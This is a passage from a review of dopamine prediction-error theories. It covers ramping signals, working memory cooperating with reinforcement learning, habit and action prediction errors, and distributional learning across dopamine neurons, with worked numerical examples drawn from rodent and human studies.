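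The dopamine signal also showed a slower kind of learning. When a single reward interrupted a series of omissions on the same path, it left a bump in the signal that moved further back from the port on each later run, as in simple temporal-difference learning. A model with both kinds of updating accounted for the signal better than a model with only one.

Priestley and Akam simulated the first of these effects on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent alternated between two starting corners and found a reward half the time. A reward raised the ramp on the next trial, even though the agent then started from the other corner. For this simulation they lowered the planner's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.1, and the first reviewer asked why. The choice matters because a single reward moves an expected reward of 0.5 to 0.75 at the higher rate but only to 0.55 at the lower one. The reviewer suggested fitting the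 rate to the rats' trial-by-trial data, which could show whether 0.5 or 0.1 is closer.

We also need to explain why these ramps were positive on average. Once cached values have caught up with a port that gives reward half the time, the model produces a rising ramp after a reward and a falling one after an omission, and the two cancel. But the rats met a new arrangement of barriers at the start of every session and ran about 200 trials in it, so at a learning rate of 0.01, their cached values could easily have lagged behind for the whole session.

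### Is the ramp a value?

Krausz and colleagues themselves favour a simpler reading, in which the ramp represents value rather than an error. Dopamine at each point in their maze closely followed that point's value, the expected reward discounted for distance. It also predicted how fast the rat would run a moment later, as expected if dopamine motivates effort. De Jong (2025), in *Dopamine ramps encode discounted future value on a moment-by-moment basis*, favours the same reading.

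A close match between dopamine and value doesn't show whether dopamine signals value or a prediction error, though. When the cached values are near zero, Priestley and Akam's error is 0.45 times the inferred value of the next place, for k = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. Plotted along the track, it would therefore have the same shape as a value. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change value suddenly or hold it constant.

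*A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (Kim, Malik and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which mice saw a virtual corridor move past at a constant speed towards a drop of water, whether or not they ran. On some trials the scene jumped forward, suddenly bringing the mouse nearer to the water. If dopamine signals value, it should step up at the jump and then keep rising. If it signals prediction error, it should spike at the jump and then drop back, because value changes abruptly only at that moment.

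In 11 mice, activity in dopamine axons peaked at 2.25 times the height of an ordinary ramp after a long jump and 1.35 times after a short one, although both jumps ended at the same place. When the scene froze for five seconds, the signal fell to baseline, and it surged when the scene moved again. Doubling the speed of the scene made the ramp higher, though the value of each place should have stayed the same. Kim, Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen scene is the least decisive of these tests, because a mouse might have decided that the trial was over and stopped expecting a reward.

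Krausz and colleagues point to earlier recordings that seemed to support the value account. In these, dopamine in the striatum ramped up without any increase in the firing of dopamine cells, which suggested that ramps and errors have separate mechanisms. In the virtual corridor, however, the firing of 19 identified dopamine neurons did ramp up, by about 1.9 spikes per second on average. The increase was small, but calcium sensors respond slowly and exaggerate gradual changes.

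There is therefore a good case that the signal is an error, at least in the virtual corridor, but the case for Priestley and Akam's particular error is weaker. Kim, Malik and colleagues had already explained their results with an ordinary temporal-difference error, by assuming that value rises so steeply near the goal that each moment's increase is larger than the last. Two of the reviewers point out that the new model reproduces these findings but shows no advantage over the older explanation. One of them wonders whether a steep enough rise in value could also explain Guru and colleagues' results.

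The older explanation has its own flaw, which Mikhael, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Role of State Uncertainty in the Dynamics of Dopamine*. Errors change values as well as reflecting them, so if every step towards the goal gives a positive error, every value along the way should keep rising, and it is unclear how the values could settle. This isn't a problem on Priestley and Akam's account, because the values are still rising, and the ramp disappears when they stop.

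The frozen scene is harder for Priestley and Akam to explain. Suppose the scene stops where the inferred value is 0.9 and the cached value is 0.3. The next state is then the same place, so the formula gives 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24, and the signal would stay well above baseline throughout the pause. In their simulation, they switched off the influence of inferred values during the pause, assuming that an animal standing still in an unrewarded place predicts no reward. That may be true, but the fall to baseline then depends on this assumption as well as the formula.

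### One value seen with two degrees of precision

Mikhael and colleagues explain ramps with only one value system. They assume that an animal is never quite sure where it is, so its estimate of value is an average over several nearby places. Because value rises more and more steeply towards the goal, this average is too high. For example, a place five steps from a reward of 1 is worth 0.59, but a mouse there that thinks it is equally likely to be two or eight steps away averages 0.81 and 0.43 to get 0.62.

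The overestimate is larger for a place the mouse has yet to reach than for the place it is in, since arriving brings a clearer view. The target is therefore blurrier than the prediction, and systematically too high. Left alone, the mouse would learn values that are too high everywhere. Mikhael and colleagues show that it can learn the right ones if each update also takes off a small amount proportional to the value:

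change in V = αδ − βV

Learning stops when the two terms cancel, at δ = (β/α)V. If β/α is 0.05, a place worth 0.4 has a permanent error of 0.02, and a place worth 0.8 has one of 0.04. The error ramps up with value even though the values are correct and no longer changing. If precision doesn't change, β is 0 and so is the error. This would explain why ramps are usually missing in classical conditioning, where an animal hears a tone and waits, with nothing to show how close the reward is.

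To test the idea, Mikhael and colleagues gradually dimmed a virtual corridor on a quarter of the trials, so that 11 mice could see less and less as they approached the reward. As predicted, dopamine rose and then fell before the mice reached the goal. The mice kept licking in anticipation, so they still expected water. The fall in dopamine is hard for the value account to explain, because dimming the lights shouldn't make a place less valuable as the reward gets nearer.

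Priestley and Akam report that their model also reproduces this bump, without assuming that the target is blurrier than the prediction. They doubt that assumption because Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found that stimulating cells in the ventral striatum first excited dopamine neurons and then, after a delay, inhibited them. The positive and negative parts of the error would then be copies of the same signal, one delayed, and so equally blurred. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, presents the finding as support for the prediction-error theory in general.

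The first reviewer used the same finding to argue against Priestley and Akam. If the striatum sends dopamine neurons matching positive and negative signals, an input from the planner is an extra positive signal, and the cached values should overshoot. For example, suppose the cached values have reached the correct 0.81 and 0.9. If the planner simply adds half of its own 0.9 to the next place's value, the target rises to 0.9 × 1.35, or about 1.22, which leaves an error of about 0.4. To avoid this, the planner's input would have to halve the positive copy of the striatal signal and leave the negative copy alone. Nobody has shown that the circuit does this, though it might pass the planner's input through a similar filter, as the reviewer suggests.

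Ramps may also have other explanations. In *Striatal dopamine ramping may indicate flexible reinforcement learning with forgetting*, Morita and Kato (2014) suggest that stored values decay, so the animal has to relearn on each run what it has forgotten, and prediction errors never stop. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found ramps in mice only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trials themselves. Neither Priestley and Akam's formula nor Mikhael and colleagues' includes that gap, so both would need an additional explanation for its effect. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* also stresses that dopamine neurons differ from one another. Some may reflect predictions further into the future than others, which alone would produce ramps of different shapes.

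### Experiments that could decide

Priestley and Akam suggest that the planner's values reach dopamine neurons through a direct connection from the frontal cortex to the ventral tegmental area. Several of their predictions concern this pathway:

- Frontal neurons that project to the ventral tegmental area should carry inferred values in tasks where ramps occur.
- Silencing the pathway should abolish the ramps.
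- Without ramps, value signals in the striatum should develop more slowly.
- A brief stimulation of the pathway should only excite dopamine neurons, whereas stimulating the striatum excites and then inhibits them.

Silencing the pathway would separate their account from Mikhael and colleagues', in which ramps depend on what the animal can see and not on a planner. The effect on striatal learning matters most for the value account. If ramps only motivate, an animal without them might run more slowly, but after correcting for speed, it should learn the value of each place just as well. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* reports that ramps were associated with better performance on the following trial, which hints at a link with learning, but attention might both strengthen ramps and improve performance.

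The stimulation test is the most direct check on the asymmetry. If exciting the frontal pathway were followed by inhibition, as it is with the striatum, the brain would be subtracting the planner's value as well as adding it, which is the slowest of the three designs.

The timing of ramps over training could also help. In Priestley and Akam's model, ramps appear within a few trials, but in the virtual corridor they took days to develop, and the first reviewer asked for an explanation. Perhaps real mice had to learn the distances in the corridor, which the simulated planner knows from the start. If so, a ramp should grow as the mouse learns the layout and shrink as the cached values catch up. The same reviewer asked what cached values contribute, since a system driven almost entirely by inferred values might give similar results in many of these tasks. Running the simulations with several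 settings of k, as the reviewer proposed, would at least show which results depend on combining the two.

Priestley and Akam's formula also conflicts with the brain scans from the two-step task. On arrival at the second stage, where both systems share a target, it reduces to the ordinary error relative to the cached value. The ventral striatum signal that Daw and colleagues found, though disputed, fitted a prediction partway between the cached and inferred values, which is closer to having the mix on both sides of the subtraction. Recording dopamine neurons when an animal arrives at the second stage would show whether they subtract the planner's prediction.

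## When working memory already knows the answer

An agent learns cached values faster when a better-informed system contributes to the target. If that system's expectation is instead part of the prediction subtracted from the target, the error shrinks and the agent learns cached values more slowly. This slowdown may happen when people learn by trial and error and still remember what worked a few seconds ago.

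Working memory is the short-term store that holds a phone number while someone dials it. It stores a fact after one exposure, but it holds only a few items and soon loses them. In 2012 the psychologists Anne Collins and Michael Frank introduced a task that separates its contribution from that of slow reinforcement learning. The player sees one picture at a time, presses one of three buttons, and gets truthful feedback on whether the press was correct. Each picture's correct button stays the same for a whole block of trials, in which the picture appears about a dozen times, mixed in with the others. Each block uses new pictures, and the number varies from one or two up to six.

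Players master a block with few pictures after seeing each one a few times, but they learn a block with many pictures only gradually. If they had only cached values, one for each combination of picture and button, the number of pictures would make no difference, because feedback about one picture does not change the values for another. Players also do worse when more trials have passed since they last got the picture right, especially in blocks with many pictures. Both effects weaken with practice, which Collins and Frank interpret as a shift from working memory to cached values.

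Collins, Ciullo and colleagues (2017), in *Working Memory Load Strengthens Reward Prediction Errors*, fitted a model with both systems to the choices of 26 people. At the start of a block, memory's weight in the choice is:

memory's weight = ρ × min(1, K / number of pictures)

K is the number of pictures memory can hold, with a median of 4, and ρ is the player's overall reliance on memory. If K is 4 and ρ is 0.9, memory has a weight of 0.9 in a block of two pictures and 0.6 in a block of six. The median learning rate for cached values was 0.03, so one correct answer would move a cached value from 0.33 to 0.35, while memory would store the answer at once.

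### How memory could affect a cached value

No state follows the feedback, so the target is the reward, which is 1 for a correct press and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the player presses the correct button, whose cached value is 0.3, while memory predicts a reward of 0.9.

If the systems are independent, the error for the cached value is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whatever memory predicts. If memory suppresses the slow system, the error is still 0.7, but a lower learning rate reduces its effect. If the two cooperate, the subtracted prediction includes memory's expectation. With equal weights, that prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the error is 0.4. At a learning rate of 0.1, the cached value rises to 0.34 instead of 0.37. It rises less because memory already predicted the outcome, much as the light in Kamin's experiment gained little strength because the noise already predicted the shock.

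Suppression and cooperation both limit the growth of the cached value, but they produce different errors over time. In the table, both systems start at 0.3, and memory's prediction is 0.9 from the second correct answer on. The learning rate is 0.05 under suppression and 0.1 otherwise.

| Relation | Error at 1st correct answer | At 2nd | At 3rd | Cached value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
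| Suppression | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Cooperation | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

In a large block, memory has less weight, so all three relations give results closer to the first row. Suppression therefore predicts that errors shrink more slowly in small blocks than in large ones, and cooperation predicts that they shrink faster.

Cooperation has the usual drawback of a pooled prediction. If forgetting kept memory's prediction at 0.9, the error would reach zero only when the cached value rose to 1.1, which is more than any press can earn. Players see each picture too few times for this to matter, but it might matter in a longer task.

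### Weaker learning signals in easy blocks

Collins and Frank (2018), in *Within- and across-trial dynamics of human EEG reveal cooperative interplay*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 people during the task. They used each person's choices to estimate the cached value and its error on every trial, then looked for activity that tracked these estimates. Activity tracking cached value appeared about 230 milliseconds after the picture. Activity tracking the number of pictures in the block came much later, peaking at about 600 milliseconds.

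Both the value signal (p = 0.02) and the error signal after feedback (p = 0.0001) were stronger when there were more pictures to learn. This counts against independence but fits both other relations. The error signal also shrank faster over successive correct answers in small blocks (t(38) = 3.93, p = 0.0003), as cooperation predicts, and this result decided between the two. Single-trial results also supported cooperation. When activity during the choice looked more like activity under a heavy memory load, the error signal that followed was larger (p = 0.006), even after Collins and Frank controlled for the error estimated from behaviour.

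It is less clear that this signal trains the cached value. A person who remembers the answer isn't surprised to be right, and the scalp signal might reflect that general lack of surprise while neurons deeper in the brain still compute an error of 0.7 for the cached value. Collins and Frank acknowledge that scalp recordings cannot measure the striatum directly. They point to the earlier imaging study by Collins, Ciullo and colleagues, which had usable scans from 21 participants. The error signal in the striatum was also weaker in smaller blocks (p = 0.026), and the difference was larger in people who relied more on memory (ρ = 0.55, p = 0.01). But a scan could blend a small error from memory with a full-sized one from the cached value, as in the two-step task. To find out whether the cached values were trained less, an experimenter has to test them after the answers are gone from working memory.

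### Harder to learn, easier to retain

*The Tortoise and the Hare* (Collins, 2018) reports such a test. The 85 students in the final sample learned blocks of three or six pictures, did an unrelated task for about 11 minutes, and then took a surprise test, without feedback, on 54 of the pictures. They did better on the blocks of three while learning, but better on pictures from the blocks of six in the surprise test (p = 0.0003). This reversal held for 58 of the 85.

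The difference was only about 5%, but differences in past rewards do not explain it. When Collins compared only the pictures that a participant had answered correctly on all of the last six presentations, the advantage of the large blocks was stronger. If the systems were separate and competed only over the choice, participants should have retained more from the small blocks, where they had made more correct presses.

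In *Neural Index of Reinforcement Learning Predicts Improved Stimulus–Response Retention*, Rac-Lubashevsky, Cremer and colleagues (2023) had 86 people learn which button went with each of one to five pictures per block. With each added picture, people were less accurate during learning but later recalled the correct buttons better. In the 77 people with usable recordings, a stronger neural learning signal for a picture predicted better recall of its button.

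Suppression would also explain these retention results, and Collins found that suppression and cooperation fitted the students' choices equally well. The main evidence for cooperation over suppression is therefore the timing of the scalp signals. Spacing may also contribute to the retention results, since repeats of a picture are further apart in a large block and spaced practice generally helps people remember. This explanation may be compatible with the others, because a longer gap also gives working memory more time to fade.

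It is puzzling that a brain would weaken its more durable learning in this way. Collins suggests that weaker associations might be useful when things change quickly, or that memory's influence on choice may be hard to separate from its influence on expectations. A model with separate weights for the two influences fitted the choices worse than one with a single weight, which gives the second suggestion some support.

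### A slow process that mistakes do not weaken

All of these studies assumed that the slow system learns values from reward. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) challenged that assumption with seven data sets from 594 people, including the participants in the scalp and imaging studies.

The reanalysis focused on mistakes. Suppose the middle button is correct for a triangle, and a player has pressed the left button twice and never pressed the right one. If the values start at 0.33 and the learning rate is 0.1, a learner that caches values lowers the left button's value to 0.27 and leaves the right button's at 0.33. The player's next mistake should therefore be the right button more often than the left.

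In small blocks, players tended to avoid whichever wrong button they had pressed more often. In blocks of six, this avoidance disappeared in four of the five data sets that had them. In two data sets, mistakes late in a large block even tended to repeat earlier ones. Random pressing was not enough to explain this, because the amount needed would have made players much less accurate overall than they were.

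Collins first tried a slow system that learns from correct answers and ignores mistakes. It still predicted too much avoidance, since working memory has some influence even in large blocks and steers players away from recent mistakes. Something had to push the other way. The model that fitted best in all six data sets with truthful feedback replaced the cached value with a habit strength H, which rises whenever the player presses the button:

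new H = H + α(1 − H)

The target is always 1, whether or not the press was correct, so a mistake never weakens the habit. Two wrong presses of left raise its strength from 0.33 to 0.46, which makes the player more likely to repeat the mistake. The fitted model allows a smaller learning rate α after a mistake than after a correct answer, so a mistake can strengthen the habit less than a correct answer does.

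On its own, such a habit just repeats whatever the player happened to do. It becomes useful when working memory guides the player to the right button often enough to strengthen the habit of pressing it. Collins simulated this with two options that were rewarded with different probabilities. With the habit alone, choices were at chance, but when working memory supplied half the weight in the choice, the habit came to favour the better option, much as a learner of cached values would. Habit and value learning are therefore easy to confuse in a task with only one wrong option.

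In the earlier retention study, when students made a mistake in the surprise test, Collins checked whether they had pressed one wrong button more than the other during learning. When they had, they chose the less-practised wrong button only 27% of the time. If they had merely failed to learn from mistakes, they would have chosen the two equally often, unless they preferred one button from the start. In the reanalysis, adding such preferences to the value-learning models did not explain the pattern of mistakes.

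### What remains of the cooperation account

If the slow process is a habit, the studies of cooperation subtracted the wrong kind of prediction. But after a correct press, a value learner and a habit learner have the same target of 1, so their errors differ only if their stored numbers do. After a mistake, the value learner's target is 0 and the habit learner's is still 1, so if both hold 0.3, their errors are −0.3 and +0.7. The main imaging analysis measured the effect of error size only on correct trials, because players made few mistakes in small blocks. It therefore can't distinguish a reward prediction error from the error of a habit.

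The retention results are harder to fit into the new account. Players retained pictures from small blocks worse than pictures from larger ones, even though they had pressed the correct button more often in small blocks. A habit that simply counts presses should be stronger for the small-block pictures, which should make players retain them better. The seven data sets do not include either retention experiment, so the new model did not have to explain this result.

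Both findings could hold if working memory contributed to the habit's prediction. If the habit predicts a press with a strength of 0.3 and memory predicts it with 0.9, their equally weighted average is 0.6, and the error is again 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Cooperation would then still explain how memory slows the habit, but the formula would no longer include reward. This is a conjecture, and the fitted models do not test it.

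People also seem to keep some record of reward. In Rac-Lubashevsky and colleagues' experiment, correct answers earned two points more often for some pictures than for others. Participants could often tell later which of two pictures had earned more, and they were more accurate for pictures from larger blocks. A habit of pressing the right button doesn't contain that information, so it could come from a separate estimate of each picture's value, even if the choice of button depends on habit. The scalp signal of learning predicted recall of the buttons but not of the rewards (p = 0.65), which suggests that the two kinds of knowledge are at least partly separate.

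In Collins's seventh data set, 34 people received positive feedback for the correct button only 92% or 77% of the time, so adding up rewards over several trials would help. The new account, memory plus habit, again fitted best. However, the memory part of this model could average rewards over several trials, with forgetting, through the same kind of equation as a cached value. It is identified as memory by its smaller influence in large blocks. The model may therefore include incremental learning from reward but label it as memory.

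Collins also could not rule out a model that combines memory, habit and cached values. It could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, though the extra process did not improve the fit. A preprint of the reanalysis, *RL or not RL?*, described the mixture of memory and habit as having no incremental value learning of the usual kind, whereas in the published paper Collins reports finding no evidence of it. The published wording is safer because cached values may still exist and have little influence on choices in this task.

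The striatal signals need an explanation in either case. They could come from value learning that rarely affects the choice, or from more deliberate learning that uses working memory. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025), a drug study with the same task, is some evidence that dopamine matters to both systems. Many researchers still use the older interpretation. *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory* (2026), for instance, treats gradual improvement as a sign of reinforcement learning, although memory and habit together would also produce it.

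### Does one number per action suffice?

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general challenge, using a task with no pictures to memorise. The 862 participants chose repeatedly among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points, with payoffs that drifted over the 150 trials of each block. The researchers compared how well different models predicted the choices of participants whose data were not used to fit them.

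| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Best standard model with cached values | 60.6% |
| Same structure, any update rule | 60.8% |
| Update can also use the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Separate memory of past rewards and actions | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent neural network | 68.3% |

In the second model, a neural network replaced the equation that updates each cached value, so it could learn any rule that uses the old value and the new reward. This hardly improved the predictions, and the rule it learned was close to the ordinary one. The restriction to one number per action was apparently the problem, since the predictions improved once the model had a richer memory.

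In the fourth model, the value of the chosen option depends on the latest reward and a memory of earlier rewards. It does not depend on the option's old value, so Eckstein and colleagues conclude that the model computes no reward prediction error. The same 82-point reward can produce quite different values after different reward histories. Some parts of the memory reflect the last few rewards, and others reflect how high rewards have been over the whole block.

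*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) reports a simpler rule for the same data. The latest reward replaces the chosen option's value, while the values of the other options drift towards an average of recent rewards. The usual formula gives the same replacement when the learning rate is 1, because V + (r − V) = r. One could still calculate an error for the chosen option, but the old prediction cancels out and doesn't affect what the person learns.

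These results are strong evidence against treating a standard model's errors as a record of what people compute in such tasks. They are weaker evidence about slow learning when memory is full, because four options are about as many as working memory can hold in Collins and Frank's task, and drifting payoffs make old information less useful. The more successful model also learns gradually, since parts of its memory add up rewards in small steps over different lengths of time. But it has no single stored value for each action that both summarizes the past and is subtracted from the next reward.

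### Errors about actions

The habit in Collins's model has its own prediction error, 1 − H, which concerns the action taken, not the reward. Researchers call this an action prediction error. Because the habit does not predict future reward, it is not an estimator in the sense used so far. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (2020) had proposed that some dopamine neurons carry such an error, so that a habit system could learn to match the choices of a goal-directed system.

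Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal of this kind in mice. The mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go to the matching port, left or right, for a reward. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear end, rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, but hardly responded to the reward.

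Suppose a mouse expects a reward of 0.8 for going left after a low tone and goes left 90% of the time. When it goes left again, the action prediction error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, with or without a reward. The reward prediction error is +0.2 if the reward comes and −0.8 if it doesn't.

Several results fit this description. The dopamine response to the movement shrank as the mice learned (p = 0.006), and changes in speed or turning did not explain most of the decline. The response was also smaller when a mouse had made the same movement after the same sound on the previous trial. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the response to the movement grew (p = 0.01), while the response to the sound in the ventral striatum fell, as expected if the new sound predicted less reward. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on dopamine in the tail of the striatum.

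The signal also seems to help the mice learn. When Greenstreet and colleagues triggered dopamine release in the tail during the choice, the mice gradually began to favour the corresponding movement after that sound. Triggering it at the outcome had no such effect, and the mice did not seek out places where they received the stimulation. Mice without the dopamine supply to this region learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy.

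In simulations, the habit system could not learn the task alone, but it sped up learning once a reward-based system had begun to favour the right movements. The reward-based system learns from reward prediction errors and guides the habit system, a role that working memory plays in Collins's account. The mouse results therefore support the idea of a habit system that learns without reward, but they don't suggest that value learning is absent.

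A habit system that learns from an action prediction error can still learn when the planner already predicts the reward perfectly. If the habit gives the planner's chosen action a strength of 0.3, the error is 0.7, and the habit grows each time the animal repeats the action. In the mice, silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training and began to disrupt choices consistently once accuracy passed about 65%, which is what we would expect if the habit took over gradually.

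Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail also responds to threats such as loud sounds and puffs of air, and have proposed that it signals errors in predicting threat. Greenstreet and colleagues saw both movement and threat responses in the same region of the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

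## Dopamine neurons that each hold their own prediction

Two dopamine neurons can also signal different prediction errors for the same reward. Under the standard account, their errors should match, because every neuron subtracts the same prediction, the average reward. Distributional learning, an algorithm that neuroscientists borrowed from artificial intelligence, drops that assumption. Each neuron belongs to a channel, which consists of one prediction and its error. The channels all learn from the same rewards but settle on different predictions.

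### Unequal weights for good and bad surprises

In the version that Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, applied to the brain, channels differ only in how much they learn from positive and negative errors. Each channel multiplies its error δ by one of two weights, depending on the sign:

change in V = η × positive weight × δ, if δ is above 0

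change in V = η × negative weight × δ, if δ is below 0

V is the channel's prediction and η is a learning rate that all channels share.

In the earlier example, a reward of 1 arrives half the time and nothing arrives otherwise. One channel has a positive weight of 0.2 and a negative weight of 0.8. If its prediction starts at 0.5, good and bad surprises are equally large, but the bad ones count four times as much, so the prediction falls. As it falls, the bad surprises shrink and the good ones grow, until their weighted effects balance at a prediction of 0.2. There, a reward contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and an omission contributes 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16. The table adds two other channels.

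| Positive and negative weights | Prediction settles at | Error after a reward of 1 | Error after nothing | Error after a surprise reward of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

Every outcome of the gamble still produces an error in all three channels, but each channel's expected update is zero. The average error is not zero in the outer two channels. In the last channel it is (0.2 − 0.8)/2 = −0.3, and the prediction stays the same on average only because negative errors are given less weight than positive ones.

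A surprise reward of 0.5 is better than the first channel predicted and worse than the last one did. Dabney and colleagues call the first kind of channel pessimistic and the second optimistic. An optimistic channel predicts one of the better possible outcomes, so its prediction never exceeds the largest reward.

The channels' disagreement depends on uncertainty in the reward. If the reward is always 0.5, a channel that predicts less has only positive errors and a channel that predicts more has only negative ones, so all three end at 0.5, whatever their weights. If the gamble, which has the same average, then replaces the sure 0.5, every channel's first error is +0.5 or −0.5. The middle channel's expected update is 0, the pessimistic channel's is 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5)η = −0.15η, and the optimistic channel's is +0.15η. The outer channels therefore start to move apart, while a learner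 that holds only the average has nothing to learn from the switch.

This leads to an odd prediction about blocking, which Dabney and colleagues mention in their supplement. Suppose a noise signals a certain reward of 0.5, and an experimenter then adds a light and replaces the reward with the gamble. In the middle channel, the noise blocks the light. In the outer channels, the light should gain some associative strength, negative in the pessimistic one and positive in the optimistic one. These changes cancel in the average, so a test of how much reward the animal expects overall could still show complete blocking.

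An animal could use the extra predictions when its attitude to risk changes. If it needed a large meal to avoid starving, it could follow its optimistic predictions and choose an option with a small chance of a large meal. Once it had eaten, it could go back to following the average. It wouldn't have to learn new values for either change.

### Counting errors instead of measuring them

Under the rule above, a large error moves a prediction further than a small one. In quantile learning, a similar rule, the prediction takes a fixed step up after any positive error and a fixed step down after any negative one, whatever the error's size. If the step up is three times as long as the step down, the prediction settles where negative errors are three times as common as positive ones, which is the upper quartile of the rewards. Under the rule above, predictions settle on expectiles, which are related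 to the mean as quantiles are to the median.

With equally likely rewards of 1, 2 and 9, a channel with equal weights settles at the mean, 4, under expectile learning and at the median, 2, under quantile learning. If the 9 becomes 12, the mean rises to 5 but the median stays at 2. In the gamble between 0 and 1, quantile learning moves the pessimistic channel to 0 and the optimistic one to 1. The middle channel can settle anywhere in between, since half the outcomes lie on either side. Dabney and colleagues chose expectiles for their model because dopamine neurons' firing increases roughly in proportion to the error.

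When the reward lies several steps ahead, the target includes the value of the next state, and the model has to specify which channel's estimate of that value to use. In the model, each channel subtracts its own prediction but takes the next state's value from a randomly chosen channel. If an optimistic channel used its own value instead, its optimism would compound across steps. Suppose an animal has to win two coin tosses in a row to get a reward of 1, with no discounting. The correct expectile for the optimistic channel before the first toss is 0.57, but the channel settles at 0.64 if it uses its own value of 0.8 for the second toss.

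Random choice also has a flaw in this example. With the three channels in the table, the optimistic prediction before the first toss settles at 0.45, which is too low, because 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are less spread out than the real outcomes of 0 and 1. Quantile learning avoids this if there are many evenly spread channels, because picking a quantile at random is then much like picking a possible outcome at random. The problem does not arise in the mouse experiment below, because the reward ends the trial.

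### One drop of water, opposite responses

Dabney and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice that received drops of water in seven sizes, in random order: 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 microlitres. If all dopamine neurons subtract the same prediction, they should all switch from reduced to increased firing at the same drop size. The size at which a neuron switches is its reversal point, and it shows which prediction that neuron subtracts.

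The lowest reversal points fell between the two smallest drop sizes, and the highest fell between the two largest. After the same 5-microlitre drop, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline rate and 10 significantly below it. Noise does not explain the differences, because reversal points estimated from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half (R = 0.58). Differences between mice do not explain them either, because in the animal with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired above baseline and 5 below.

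A second experiment, with five other mice, used smells that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. The optimistic channel in the table would value these cues at about 0.31, 0.80 and 0.97, which puts the 50% cue about three-quarters of the way from the 10% cue to the 90% cue. The pessimistic channel would put it only about a quarter of the way. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% cue optimistically and 9 pessimistically. Chance alone would produce about 3 such neurons in total. Neighbouring cells that probably supply the predictions showed the same mixture of optimistic and pessimistic responses.

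The experimenters recorded most of these neurons on different days, so a mouse's changing expectations could have made some look optimistic and others pessimistic. Dabney and colleagues found no relation between a neuron's optimism and how eagerly the mouse licked in anticipation. Four neurons recorded in a single session also differed in optimism.

The most specific evidence is that the neurons' weights correlated with their reversal points. As predicted, neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones tended to have higher reversal points (P = 8.1 × 10⁻⁵). This counts against several simpler explanations in the supplement. For instance, if each neuron added its own fixed amount to a shared error at the time of reward, reversal points would differ but would not correlate with the steepness of the responses. If each response levelled off at a different point, noise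 could make reversal points appear to differ, but the correlation would be negative.

The result depends on which part of the response one measures. Eshel and colleagues had used the same recordings to argue that dopamine neurons share a common response, scaled up or down. That response explains 80% of the variation in the first 600 milliseconds after the reward, but only 40% if the first 200 milliseconds are excluded. Dabney and colleagues excluded that period because neurons fire an initial burst after drops of every size, which hides any negative error. If the brain learns from the whole response, including the burst, the channels' teaching signals may differ less than the later firing suggests.

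### How each error finds its own prediction

Channels can keep different predictions only if each error mostly corrects its own channel's prediction. A pooled error would give every channel the same update, so their different weights would no longer make their predictions diverge.

The wiring does not have to be exact, though. Suppose each channel in the table learns from an equal mixture of its own weighted error and the average of all three. Once the predictions centre on 0.5, that average is zero over many trials, so the channels still end at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but they take twice as long to separate. In Dabney and colleagues' simulations, fairly loose connections were also enough, provided that cells supplying a prediction connected more strongly to the dopamine neurons that correct them. Matias (2025) argues in a conference poster, *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement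 a distributional critic across the striatum*, that even dopamine neurons with widespread connections can support such channels.

Different parts of the striatum may also receive different mixtures of channels. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions*, recorded dopamine axons while mice chose between two water ports by smell. The signals resembled temporal-difference errors in all three regions, but in the dorsolateral striatum, which researchers associate with habit, they did not dip when the reward was smaller than expected. A prediction updated only by positive errors would rise to the largest possible reward and stay there. Either something else, such as gradual forgetting, lowers the predictions there, or the signal trains something other than a prediction of reward. One candidate is the habit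 in Collins's model, which mistakes do not weaken.

A simulation in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* uses channels with weights fitted to neurons that probably project to particular parts of the striatum. The channels for the dorsolateral and ventrolateral parts consistently underestimate the reward, so they would release dopamine even after a "fully predicted" one. Unequal weights alone could cause this indefinitely if the reward is uncertain, but not if the reward is certain and there is enough training, because every channel would then reach the same correct value.

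### Optimists in the monkey's frontal cortex

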